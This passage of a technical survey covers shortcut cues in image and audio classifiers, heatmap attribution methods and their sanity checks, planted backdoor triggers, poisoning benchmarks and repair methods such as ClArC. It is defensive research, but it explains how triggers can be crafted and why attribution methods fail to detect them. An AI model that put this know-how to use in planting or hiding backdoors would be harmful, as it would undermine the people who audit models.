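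## Can heatmaps reveal the wrong cues a model relies on?

Heatmaps have exposed wrong cues that years of accuracy testing missed. The standard example comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes long used to compare image classifiers. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used LRP to examine a deep neural network and a Fisher vector classifier on these photographs. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that summarises the texture of an image area by area and feeds the summary to a linear classifier. The two found horses almost equally well, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

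The neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the other classifier's was brightest on a copyright tag in the bottom left corner. Lapuschkin and colleagues found similar tags on about a fifth of the horse photographs in the dataset. The tags were in both the training and test sets, so a classifier that had learned to detect them was scored as if it recognised horses.

The heatmap only raised a suspicion, which the researchers tested by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. The Fisher vector classifier did detect a horse when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow. The original Clever Hans failed a similar test. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), he couldn't answer when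 he couldn't see his questioner's face.

The Fisher vector classifier also recognised boats mainly by the water beneath them, and it classified a shipwreck on dry land as an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute its reliance on such cues to the small dataset and the classifier's design, which gives each area of the image its own weights and so makes it easy to learn a mark that always appears in the same corner. The network had already learned to recognise many animals from ImageNet, a much larger dataset. Inspecting the data could therefore have revealed the tag, but not which model used it.

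Sometimes a region with no relevance in the heatmap suggests that a model relies on the wrong cues. For a network that had learned to play the Atari game Video Pinball, the heatmaps showed no relevance on the flippers. The network was scoring by nudging the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a switch.

### Sorting heatmaps instead of reading them

Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow, and a person can easily miss a pattern that appears in only some of them. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps of a class into groups. They compute an LRP heatmap for every image in the class, shrink each heatmap to a 20 by 20 grid, and link it to its nearest neighbours, setting $w_{ij}=1$ if heatmaps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise.

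The number of groups comes from a matrix called the graph Laplacian, $L=D-W$, where $W$ holds the links and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds the number of links each heatmap has. For any list $v$ of one number per heatmap,

$$v^{\top}Lv=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}(v_i-v_j)^2$$

This is zero only if linked heatmaps always have the same number. If the heatmaps form four groups with no links between them, there are four independent ways to assign the numbers so that this holds, and $L$ has exactly four eigenvalues equal to zero. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the user looks for a run of eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump. The user then inspects a few examples from each group.

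SpRAy found that the Fisher vector classifier recognised horses in four ways. One group of heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted the hurdles and other surroundings of a riding competition. The other two highlighted the copyright tag, one in upright photographs and the other in landscape ones. Clustering the photographs themselves did not separate the tagged ones, because the tag covers very few pixels but has a much larger effect on the heatmaps.

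SpRAy also found a wrong cue in the neural network that Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they inspected heatmaps of all 20 classes by hand. The network needed square inputs, so they had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels along its edges. This usually added plain blue bands to the top and bottom of a photograph of a plane in flight, and in one cluster of "aeroplane" heatmaps those bands were highlighted. The researchers tried five other ways of making the photographs square. All five lowered the average "aeroplane" score for photographs of aeroplanes, and filling the bands with random noise lowered it most. In photographs of other things, bands of a suitable plain colour raised the "aeroplane" score. Inspecting the original photographs would not have revealed this cue, because the preprocessing created it.

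Heatmaps can also indicate that a model doesn't rely on a suspected cue. The network did better on horse photographs that included hurdles, which suggested that hurdles were another wrong cue. Its heatmaps showed relevance on the horses, which were photographed from the front in mid-jump, and little on the hurdles.

SpRAy needs enough similar heatmaps to form a cluster, and someone still has to work out what the cluster means. A copyright tag in a fixed corner on a fifth of the images is close to an ideal case for it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested SpRAy where data were scarce and very few training images went against the wrong cue, and found that it struggled with such severe imbalance and with complex features.

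### X-rays, pretrained models and a planted cough

Wrong cues do more harm in medicine. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups trained networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays, taking the positive and negative images from different sources. Any consistent difference between the sources then predicted the label perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reproduced this approach with 112,120 negative X-rays from one American hospital and 408 positive ones from scientific publications and websites. The network did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals.

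To find out why, they used Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, in this case COVID-negative X-rays. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm, arrows drawn on the image, and the laterality markers, which label the left or right side of the body and differed in style between the two sources.

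DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The log-odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, an increase of about a millionfold in the negative image's predicted odds. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, none lowered the positive image's score further, and only four raised the negative image's score more. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, raised the log-odds by 6.57. These figures come from individual images, so they show that the cues can strongly affect a prediction, but not how often they decide a diagnosis.

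Testing at a new hospital doesn't always expose such cues. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. If either is related to COVID-19 status in both places, a network can use it and still pass the external test. A heatmap can hint at such a cue but may be hard to interpret. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, heatmaps of correct positive predictions mostly highlighted clinically relevant areas, but the finer gradient maps also highlighted heart-monitor wiring, breathing tubes and annotations. Without an edit like the marker swap, it is difficult to know how much those details affected the predictions.

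All these models learned from labelled images. Many developers now start from a pretrained model that has learned general-purpose image representations without task labels, and train a small classifier on top. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for wrong cues in these representations. Representations have no class score to explain, so they used BiLRP, an extension of LRP that divides the similarity between two images among pairs of features, one from each image.

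They first examined PubMedCLIP, a pretrained model for medical images. It represented pairs of COVID-positive X-rays as similar largely because both images had text on them. A COVID-19 classifier built on PubMedCLIP reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes, but had a false positive rate of 40% on the more varied of its two data sources.

The general-purpose model CLIP relied partly on a logo in the corner of garbage-truck photographs. When Kauffmann and colleagues put a logo on every truck picture, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Two other pretrained models, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, relied on the truck itself, so the cue again depended on the model as well as the data. In photographs of fish, however, all three models responded to the people and barely to the fish. Any classifier built on a pretrained model can inherit its wrong cues.

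Anomaly detectors, which learn what normal examples look like and flag examples that differ, also rely on wrong cues. Every detector studied in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) did so at least some of the time.

The heatmaps in most of these studies are hard to score because nobody knew the wrong cue in advance. Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, avoided this problem by planting a cue. They added a cough at a random point in every "happy" recording in a four-class collection of emotional speech. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures how well a classifier separates one class from the rest, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The AUC for "happy" rose from 0.761 to 0.943 when the coughs were present.

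Their attribution method was related to occlusion. They silenced parts of a recording in thousands of combinations, noted the model's output each time, and fitted a simpler model that estimated the importance of each tenth of a second. The scores located the coughs with an AUC of 0.92. For a model trained on the original recordings, an example heatmap instead peaked at the word "great" and gave the added cough little importance.

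The set-up resembles a clean-label poisoning attack, but it was an easy test because every "happy" recording had a cough, and the cough was brief and unlike speech. An attacker would probably choose a less obvious cue and add it to fewer recordings.

### From a wrong cue to a trigger

A heatmap that highlights the copyright tag on a horse photograph shows only that the tag counted towards "horse" when there was a horse in the picture. An attacker needs the tag to work without the horse and to outweigh the evidence for whatever is really there, as it did in the doctored sports car image. The attacker must also be able to add the cue to an input. Adding a tag, a logo or a cough is easy, but changing a patient's sex in an X-ray is harder. Finally, the attacker has to know about the cue, but may be able to guess it from a public dataset without access to the model.

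When these conditions hold, the cue works like a trigger that nobody planted. Attackers don't need access to the training data or an optimised pattern, but they can't choose the pattern or the target class and are limited to the associations the model happened to learn in training.

An accidental trigger may also be weak. Adding a logo to every truck picture lowered the accuracy of the classifier built on CLIP by 4.5 percentage points, so most of its answers were still right. By contrast, the yellow square that Gu and colleagues planted as a trigger in their traffic-sign detector made it misclassify about nine in ten stop signs. Lapuschkin and colleagues demonstrated the copyright tag's effect on individual pictures, so their results don't give an attack success rate.

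Reese and colleagues discuss such "natural Trojans" in part of the TrojAI report. They came to prefer the term "natural vulnerabilities", because "Trojan" suggests that someone intended the weakness. They define a natural vulnerability as an input feature that someone can alter to change the predicted label without changing the true class. Their example is a network that classifies buildings in satellite images and has learned to associate football pitches with schools. An adversary who knew this could hide a military base by building a football pitch on it.

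They also propose a way to measure the weakness. Let $M=1$ when the model makes an error, let $y$ be the true class, and let $Z$ be an attribute that ought not to matter, such as the time of day. The effect of changing the attribute from $z'$ to $z$ is the change in the error rate:

$$P(M=1\mid Z=z,\,Y=y)-P(M=1\mid Z=z',\,Y=y)$$

This gives the causal effect only if the attribute is independent of the class and of the other attributes, which Reese and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. They tried the measure on a network that sorted satellite images into about 60 types of site with 67% accuracy. Its error rate on military facilities was markedly different for images taken between 8 and 9 in the morning, with a z-score of −14.3. They searched many time windows for the largest score, so that figure overstates the strength of the evidence. The search used recorded information about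 each image, not heatmaps. The time of day would be hard to see in a heatmap because it affects light and shadow across the whole scene.

In another experiment, they looked for trigger-like patches in clean and backdoored networks that recognise traffic signs. For each network, they optimised a patch to push signs into a wrong class. After they set aside the patches that overlapped with a planted trigger, clean and backdoored networks were about equally vulnerable. Small patches on the sign, the size of the programme's own triggers, never exceeded an 80% attack success rate, while planted triggers almost always reached 100%. The content of the patch also mattered, since random noise or an unfamiliar traffic sign of that size almost always succeeded less than 10% of the time.

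Clean networks therefore have weaknesses that resemble backdoors but are less reliable. It is less clear whether these weaknesses come from wrong cues, because an optimised patch can exploit any weakness in a network, including ones unrelated to any feature of the training data. The tagged car and the swapped X-ray markers are better evidence of a link between wrong cues and these weaknesses, since in both cases the researchers started from a cue that a heatmap had highlighted and changed the output by moving it.

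Searching for wrong cues is therefore a security check as well as a quality test. If an outsider could copy a cue, doing so is an easy attack that a defender can test for and, if possible, prevent by removing the model's reliance on that cue, though repairing a trained model has its own difficulties.

### Where the link stops

Some cues have no clear shape that a heatmap can show. Kauffmann and colleagues examined a simple anomaly detector for factory products that compares each new image with its closest matches among normal ones. Its pixel heatmaps mostly highlighted the real defects, but they also showed some unexplained relevance in the background. The researchers then recomputed the relevance by spatial frequency, which separates broad shapes from fine detail, and traced the background relevance to very fine detail. When they switched to a better method of shrinking the images, which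 removes such detail, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%.

That cue was almost invisible in the pictures but could be identified once the heatmap was in the right form. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) warn in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* that attribution methods can also miss a model's sensitivity to an object's size or position, the colour profile, or the absence of a feature.

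The small pixel-level perturbations in classic adversarial examples may correspond to no cue at all. If an attacker applies the fast gradient sign method to the score for class $k$, with a shift of $\varepsilon$, the score rises to a first approximation by

$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left|\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 values. If the average gradient is 0.001 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, changing each value adds an average of 0.00001 to the score, but together the changes add about 1.5, which can be enough to change the prediction. No region stands out, and the pattern of changes need not resemble anything in the training data. SpRAy would not detect this attack, because it looks for strategies that recur across ordinary images. Removing the copyright tag from the training photographs would stop the attack that uses the tag, but the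 combined effect of many small changes could remain as large as before.

Large patches consistently fooled the traffic-sign networks that Reese and colleagues attacked, even though those networks had been through adversarial training of varying strength.

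## How often do heatmaps miss or misstate what the model uses?

In the copyright tag and X-ray marker cases, the heatmap pointed to something real, and editing the image confirmed it. These successes don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many other cues the same heatmaps missed. To measure one, researchers need a setting where they know at least part of the right answer. They can destroy what a network has learned and check whether its heatmaps change, as they should, or plant a cue and check whether the heatmaps mark it. Popular methods have done badly on both kinds of test, though critics have also found fault with the tests. These tests cover ordinary errors, without an attacker trying to manipulate the heatmap.

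### Heatmaps of networks that have learned nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers and recomputed the heatmaps. A heatmap that looks the same afterwards can't have depended on anything the network learned. They randomised the weights in stages, starting at the output layer and working down. Their largest network, the ImageNet classifier Inception v3, took 17 stages. They also used small networks trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing.

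The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU in the backward pass, failed badly. Its heatmaps stayed the same no matter how much of the network was random. The heatmaps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, also stayed the same.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In heatmaps for a photograph of a bird, the bird's shape was still visible after several stages of randomisation, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But when Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs of the scores, the rank correlation with the original heatmap dropped to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the class, had become arbitrary.

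Scores of the form $R_i=x_i g_i$ multiply the gradient $g$ by the input $x$, so the picture remains visible in the heatmap even if the gradient is pure noise. If a digit is drawn on a background of zeros, every background pixel scores zero whatever the weights, so the digit stands out even for an untrained network. LRP with the epsilon rule gives scores close to gradient times input, so it shares this weakness.

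In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to more than 95% accuracy on them. These networks had memorised the training set and could only guess on new images. Heatmaps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input still showed the digits clearly, and Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake these heatmaps for legitimate explanations.

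"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also compared the heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that marks sharp transitions without using a model. Some were strikingly similar. A network with a single convolutional layer helps to explain why. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the neighbouring units are active. In a uniform area the pattern of active units is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too, while at an edge the pattern changes. The architecture can therefore outline objects before the network has learned anything. A trigger such as a yellow square on a stop sign also has sharp edges. A heatmap may outline the square only because of those edges, in which case it would outline it on a clean network too.

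### Does a bigger change mean a better heatmap?

Several researchers replied that the randomisation test was too harsh on some methods. Sundararajan and Taly pointed out in 2018 that Integrated Gradients passes if its attributions keep their signs. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise found that, for every tested method that does not modify gradients during the backward pass, the heatmaps change when the model's weights are randomised.

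*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) attributes failed sanity checks to the choice of task. If a picture contains only one object, a good heatmap of a trained network will highlight that object, but so will an edge-like heatmap of a random network. Yona and Greenfeld therefore built pictures with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The heatmaps, even those from guided backpropagation, highlighted whichever object determined the label and looked different from those of a random network.

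In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argued that the randomisation test can reward bad heatmaps. They compared it with a faithfulness test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks. For each photograph, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions one after another with blurred copies and recorded how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on the faithfulness test, but the randomisation test roughly reversed that order.

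One reason lies in how the test measures similarity. A common choice is the structural similarity index, which compares two heatmaps $A$ and $B$ patch by patch and includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

Here $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a constant. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so the index is very small. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh noise each time would therefore get a nearly perfect result. The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which probably explains some of their success in the original test.

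The other reason is that randomising the upper layers preserves part of the network's behaviour. Binder and colleagues kept the lower layers of a VGG-16 network and randomised the rest. LRP still highlighted faces, hats and the outline of a fish, and gave little relevance to a lake and to grass. If the lower layers don't respond to the lake, the layers above can't either, so a faithful heatmap has to leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation.

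Large activations also tend to remain influential after randomisation. A theorem in the same paper applies to two equally large groups of units, where every activation in one group is at least ten times every activation in the other. If the stronger group contributes positively to a randomly weighted unit, the chance that the weaker group contributes more is at most about 3%. In ResNet-34, whose skip connections copy activations past each block of layers, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones after one layer was randomised, so a faithful heatmap should barely change.

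Several members of this group helped to invent LRP. Their preferred test also has a weakness, because a photograph with blurred patches isn't a normal input. They concede that heatmaps should change when the weights change and that faithfulness tests are imperfect. Their arguments are most convincing when the lower layers are intact, but guided backpropagation hardly changed even when every layer was random. They recommend using randomisation as a pass-or-fail check and not to rank the methods that pass, which seems right.

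*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) and its successor, *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), propose two variants intended to repair the test. One takes repeated samples to reduce the influence of noise. The other drops the similarity measure and checks how much more complex the heatmap becomes after full randomisation. Hedström et al. report that both variants make the results more reliable.

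The old version of the randomisation test is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises a new image transformer layer by layer, finds that its heatmaps change a great deal, and takes this as evidence that they show what the model uses. That conclusion doesn't follow, because heatmaps made of random noise would have changed as much.

### Planting a trigger and looking for it

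A more direct approach is to give a network a backdoor, so that the researchers know which part of the image should matter. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, did this with ImageNet classifiers. They planted twelve backdoors and used the four with a visible patch to test heatmaps:

- a smiley emoji on any image led to "bullfrog";
- a clownfish on any image led to "albatross";
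- a green star on a wallet led to "orangutan";
- a strawberry on a red wolf led to "goose".

They put each 64×64-pixel patch into one in 3,000 of the training images, which were 224×224 pixels. They varied its colours and position and blurred its edges, so that the network couldn't simply learn to respond to a sharp border. Attack success rates ranged from 92.0% to 98.0%. With all twelve backdoors in place, accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

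Casper and colleagues then took 100 images with patches, all from outside the target class, and computed heatmaps for two backdoored networks, a ResNet50 and a VGG19. They report using 16 attribution methods, but their description names only 15. For each heatmap, they measured the pixel-by-pixel correlation with a mask that was 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. They did the same with an edge detector.

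Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. The gradient, LIME (which fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one input), a sampling version of Shapley values and two other perturbation methods did slightly better than it on average. LRP, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation were among the methods that did not. This is a poor result for methods that a defender might use to find a trigger, because the test was easy, with a trigger in every image that covered about 8% of the area.

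The scoring was severe, however. Suppose a network has learned to recognise the smiley by its mouth, and a heatmap marks exactly that tenth of the patch and nothing else. If $p$ is the patch's share of the image and $q$ the marked share of the patch, the correlation is

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{q(1-p)}{1-qp}}$$

With $p=0.082$ and $q=0.1$, this comes to about 0.30, even though the heatmap is perfectly faithful and would show a person where the patch is. Occlusion has an advantage here because it covers whole blocks, which makes its heatmap blocky. The mask is also not quite right for the green star and the strawberry. The star works only on a wallet, so the network has to use the wallet too, and a faithful heatmap should give the wallet some of the score.

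Casper and colleagues warn against treating failure on their benchmark as strong evidence that a tool is worthless. They also point out that networks learn planted triggers unusually strongly, so real faults may be harder to find.

Research on whether heatmaps help people find faults has also been discouraging. Adebayo and others (2020) studied whether heatmaps help people identify simple bugs in a model, and Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) studied whether they help people predict what a model will do. Casper and colleagues interpret both studies as finding that the methods generally work poorly for debugging. On one task in the 2021 study, heatmaps were less useful than example images.

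### A benchmark that puts the clean pixels back

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, set four conditions for a good test:

- The network must stay the same throughout, which rules out randomising or retraining it.
- The inputs must stay close to the training data, which rules out blanking out pixels.
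- There must be a correct answer to check the heatmap against.
- The measure must register small differences between heatmaps.

They argue that an earlier backdoor benchmark by Lin, Lee and Celik didn't ensure that the trigger alone changed the prediction. The same objection applies to the star and the wallet.

Their own benchmark, BackX, begins with a clean image $x$ and a copy $\tilde{x}$ that contains the trigger. An attribution method scores the pixels of $\tilde{x}$ for the attacker's target class. The mask $S$ is 1 for the highest-scoring share of pixels and 0 for the rest, and the benchmark swaps the clean pixels back in wherever $S$ is 1:

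$$\hat{x}=\tilde{x}\odot(1-S)+x\odot S$$

If the heatmap highlights the trigger, the swap removes it and the attack fails. Swapping other pixels changes nothing, because the two images are identical there. This also avoids the problem with Casper and colleagues' correlation, since the swap can still stop the attack when the heatmap highlights only the decisive part of a trigger. Yang and colleagues report the attack success rate after the swap, the share of the trigger that the mask covers, and how far the scores of the target class and the true class return to their clean values.

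The researchers tested nine methods on networks trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and German traffic signs. The triggers were either a semi-transparent watermark, which worked on at least 99.8% of images in the main experiments, or an invisible pattern that differed from image to image. Methods based on the gradient or on integrating it mostly did better than the coarse Grad-CAM family. Gradient methods were best on CIFAR-10, while integration methods were best on traffic signs and more consistent across datasets. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, was one of the two best at locating the important pixels. Every method was better at lowering the score of the attacker's class than at restoring the score of the true class.

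These results are more encouraging than Casper and colleagues' but hard to compare with them. Yang and colleagues left out occlusion, LIME and SHAP because they consider perturbation methods unreliable and computationally demanding. This excluded the one method that had clearly succeeded in the earlier test. They also left out LRP because it can violate completeness and implementation invariance, so the benchmark provides no evidence for or against LRP as a way to find triggers.

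The results also depend on details that many users overlook. Gradient methods did well only when the absolute values of their scores were used. Grad-CAM methods worked better when used to explain the final probabilities, and integration methods worked better when used to explain the raw class scores. Casper and colleagues scaled their heatmaps from −1 to 1, so a strong negative score on the trigger would have lowered a method's correlation.

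Making the watermark more visible didn't help heatmaps locate it, and raising the share of poisoned training images from 0.1% to 10% had little effect. Yang and colleagues suggest that a clear trigger is easy to learn, so the network needs to adjust its weights less to respond to it. Defenders therefore can't assume that a heatmap will catch even obvious triggers.

### What completeness cannot guarantee

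Completeness, one of the properties that Yang and colleagues required, sounds reassuring, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for some purposes it gives no assurance at all. They consider a user who looks at a feature's score and tries to infer how the model would respond if that feature changed within some range around its present value. The proof has four premises:

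- The method is complete, so the scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline.
- The method is linear. If the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score depends only on its own function.
- At least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes that interest the user.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it.

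Integrated Gradients and SHAP (Lundberg and Lee's family of Shapley-value methods) satisfy the first two premises. A black image usually satisfies the third, and ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the fourth.

A model with one feature is enough to show the idea. Let $t$ be the strength of a watermark, with $t=0$ as the baseline and $t=1$ in the image at hand, and consider three models:

$$A(t)=0,\qquad B(t)=|2t-1|-1,\qquad C(t)=1-|2t-1|$$

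All three models output 0 at $t=0$ and at $t=1$, so any complete method has to give the watermark a score of 0. The score is therefore the same for $A$, which ignores the watermark, for $B$, whose output around $t=1$ rises as the watermark gets stronger, and for $C$, whose output there falls. Two models can also behave identically around $t=1$ and get different scores because they differ at the baseline. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

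Bilodeau and colleagues state the conclusion in terms of a test that uses only the scores to decide between two kinds of behaviour, such as "ignores the watermark" and "reacts to it". Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a reaction when there is one, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting that there is none. In the worst case over all models in the class,

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

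A coin toss achieves this with one half for each. No cleverer reading of the same scores can promise more.

The theorem concerns guarantees over every model in a rich class, so heatmaps might be more reliable on the networks that training produces. It also covers only methods that are complete and linear, which excludes the plain gradient. At $t=1$ the gradient is 0, 2 and −2 for the three models, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always identifies sensitivity to small enough changes. LRP falls outside the theorem whenever its relevance doesn't add up to the difference from a baseline, but that isn't evidence that LRP is reliable.

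Complete methods can also give correct attributions for a change other than the one of interest. Moving the watermark all the way from 1 to 0 does leave the output of $B$ unchanged. A defender who had the same photograph without the sticker could use it as the baseline for Integrated Gradients. The attributions of the sticker's pixels would then add up to the whole difference in output, and all other pixels would get zero. But a defender with both photographs could simply compare the two predictions.

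Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the worst case occurs in trained networks, using five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They changed one feature at a time, usually by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the scores predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance on almost every dataset. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on images. The image result is weaker evidence about triggers and copyright tags, because each feature tested was a single pixel and these marks cover many, although the theorem does extend to groups of features.

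Their alternative is to query the model directly. For one feature, if the model's output can't change faster than $L$ times the change in the feature, $n$ random queries detect a reaction of size $\varepsilon$ within a range $\delta$ with sensitivity

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

and never raise a false alarm. With $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, five queries give 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features, and for ten watermark pixels they put it at roughly 20,000 queries for more than 90%. Checking a specific suspicion is much cheaper. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers on two X-rays, they had already decided which change to try, and the heatmap had helped them to choose it.

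*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that methods satisfying the standard axioms tend to produce similar attributions. Some users find it reassuring when Integrated Gradients and a Shapley method agree on a heatmap, but this agreement may reflect the shared axioms more than the network.

Cues that occur together create another difficulty. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are strongly correlated. "Complete" here seems to mean that the ranking orders every pair of features. Suppose that every photograph with a copyright tag also contains a riding hurdle, and that one network relies on the tag while an equally accurate one relies on the hurdle. Rankings faithful to each network will differ, and a single ranking for both will be wrong about one of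 them. Declaring a tie avoids the contradiction but leaves the two cues unordered. A defender who retrains a model on the same data can therefore get a different heatmap even if the attribution method isn't at fault.

### Triggers that no available image contains

In both backdoor benchmarks, the heatmaps explained images that already had the trigger in them. A buyer with only clean test images is in a much worse position. Suppose the model's score for the attacker's target class has the form

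$$f(x)=g(x)+c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t(x)-b)$$

where $g$ is an ordinary classifier's score, $t(x)$ measures how closely the image matches the trigger, $b$ is a threshold and $c$ is large. On a clean image, $t(x)$ is below $b$. The last term is then zero and stays zero under small changes. The gradient, gradient times input and basic LRP produce exactly the heatmap of $g$, the model without a backdoor. Integrated Gradients would differ only if the path from the baseline happened to cross the threshold, and occlusion only if a covering square happened to resemble the trigger. A million clean images would reveal no more than one.

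Real networks are messier than this, but the trigger neurons in Gu and colleagues' sign detector behave much like the last term. Even a perfectly faithful attribution method could miss such a backdoor, because the model isn't using it on the images being examined.

The limit doesn't affect all defenders equally. An attacker has to include the trigger in an input to use it, so a system that checks inputs as they arrive will receive the trigger during an attack. Someone with the poisoned training set has it too, though perhaps in only one image out of 3,000. Even when defenders have the trigger, a heatmap may add little. If a network labels a wallet with a green star on it "orangutan", the label is suspicious without a heatmap. Casper and colleagues make a similar point about ordinary validation data, for which directly examining how the network handles the images may work as well as an attribution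 method.

As an alternative, Casper and colleagues studied feature synthesis methods, which construct the trigger from the network itself. These methods start from noise or a generated image and adjust it until the network gives a chosen answer. The study showed the results of nine such methods to 1,000 people, with 100 people seeing each method's results and another 100 seeing all nine combined. Participants had to pick the real trigger from eight options, so guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time. People did clearly better than that with the best methods, but no method enabled them to identify the triggers more than half the time on average. When the trigger was a style applied to the whole image, such as the texture of elephant skin, no method helped people find it.

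## Can a wrong cue be removed from a trained model?

The simplest repair is to delete every training image that contains the cue and train a new model. But this also discards the useful information in those images, retraining can take a lot of computation, and a buyer of a finished model doesn't have the images. Most researchers therefore try to change the existing model. They usually start with a cue that a heatmap has already exposed and some images with and without it.

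### Projecting out a direction

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) proposed Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*. They assume that a cue shifts a hidden layer's activations in roughly the same direction in every image. To find that direction, they train a linear classifier to separate the activations of images with the cue from those of images without it. The classifier's weights, scaled to length one, give the direction $v$, called a concept activation vector.

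The projective version of ClArC then corrects every activation $a$ as the model runs:

$$a' = a - v\,v^{\top}(a-z)$$

Here $z$ is the average activation of images without the cue. The formula measures how far $a$ lies along $v$ and resets that distance to the clean average.

In a layer with two units, an image with activation $(4,2)$ has a component of $0.6\times4+0.8\times2=4$ along the direction $v=(0.6,\,0.8)$. If clean images average 1, the method subtracts the excess, $3v=(1.8,\,2.4)$, and passes on $(2.2,\,-0.4)$. This reduces the component along $v$ to 1 without retraining the model or changing anything at right angles to $v$.

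The augmentative version instead adds the cue to images of every class, either in the picture or as a shift along $v$, and trains the model further. The cue then no longer predicts the label, so the model has to use other features. When the shift is in a hidden layer, the layers below it stay frozen, because otherwise the network could learn to represent the cue in a different direction.

Anders and colleagues first tried augmentation on handwritten digits, colouring 20% of the images of one digit. Some networks dropped to about 10% accuracy when every test image had that colour. After further training with coloured examples of all ten digits, the networks performed almost as well on coloured images as on ordinary ones, where they scored about 99%. The team then tested augmentation on ImageNet, where many "jigsaw puzzle" photographs contain a pattern of puzzle pieces. Adding this pattern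 to every test image made an uncorrected model's accuracy collapse, and augmentation raised it to about 50%. Augmentation made little difference for a watermark on photographs of garbage trucks, but the watermark had barely affected the uncorrected model either.

Their tests in hidden layers looked better but were partly circular, because they simulated the cue by adding $v$ to the activations, which projecting along $v$ is bound to undo. They therefore used LRP to check what $v$ represented. In one case the cue was rounded image corners in photographs of stoles (a kind of shawl), but every photograph with rounded corners also showed the same person in the same blue stole. Projection in a deep layer mainly reduced the relevance of the stole, while the relevance of the corners increased.

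### Repairing one cue after another

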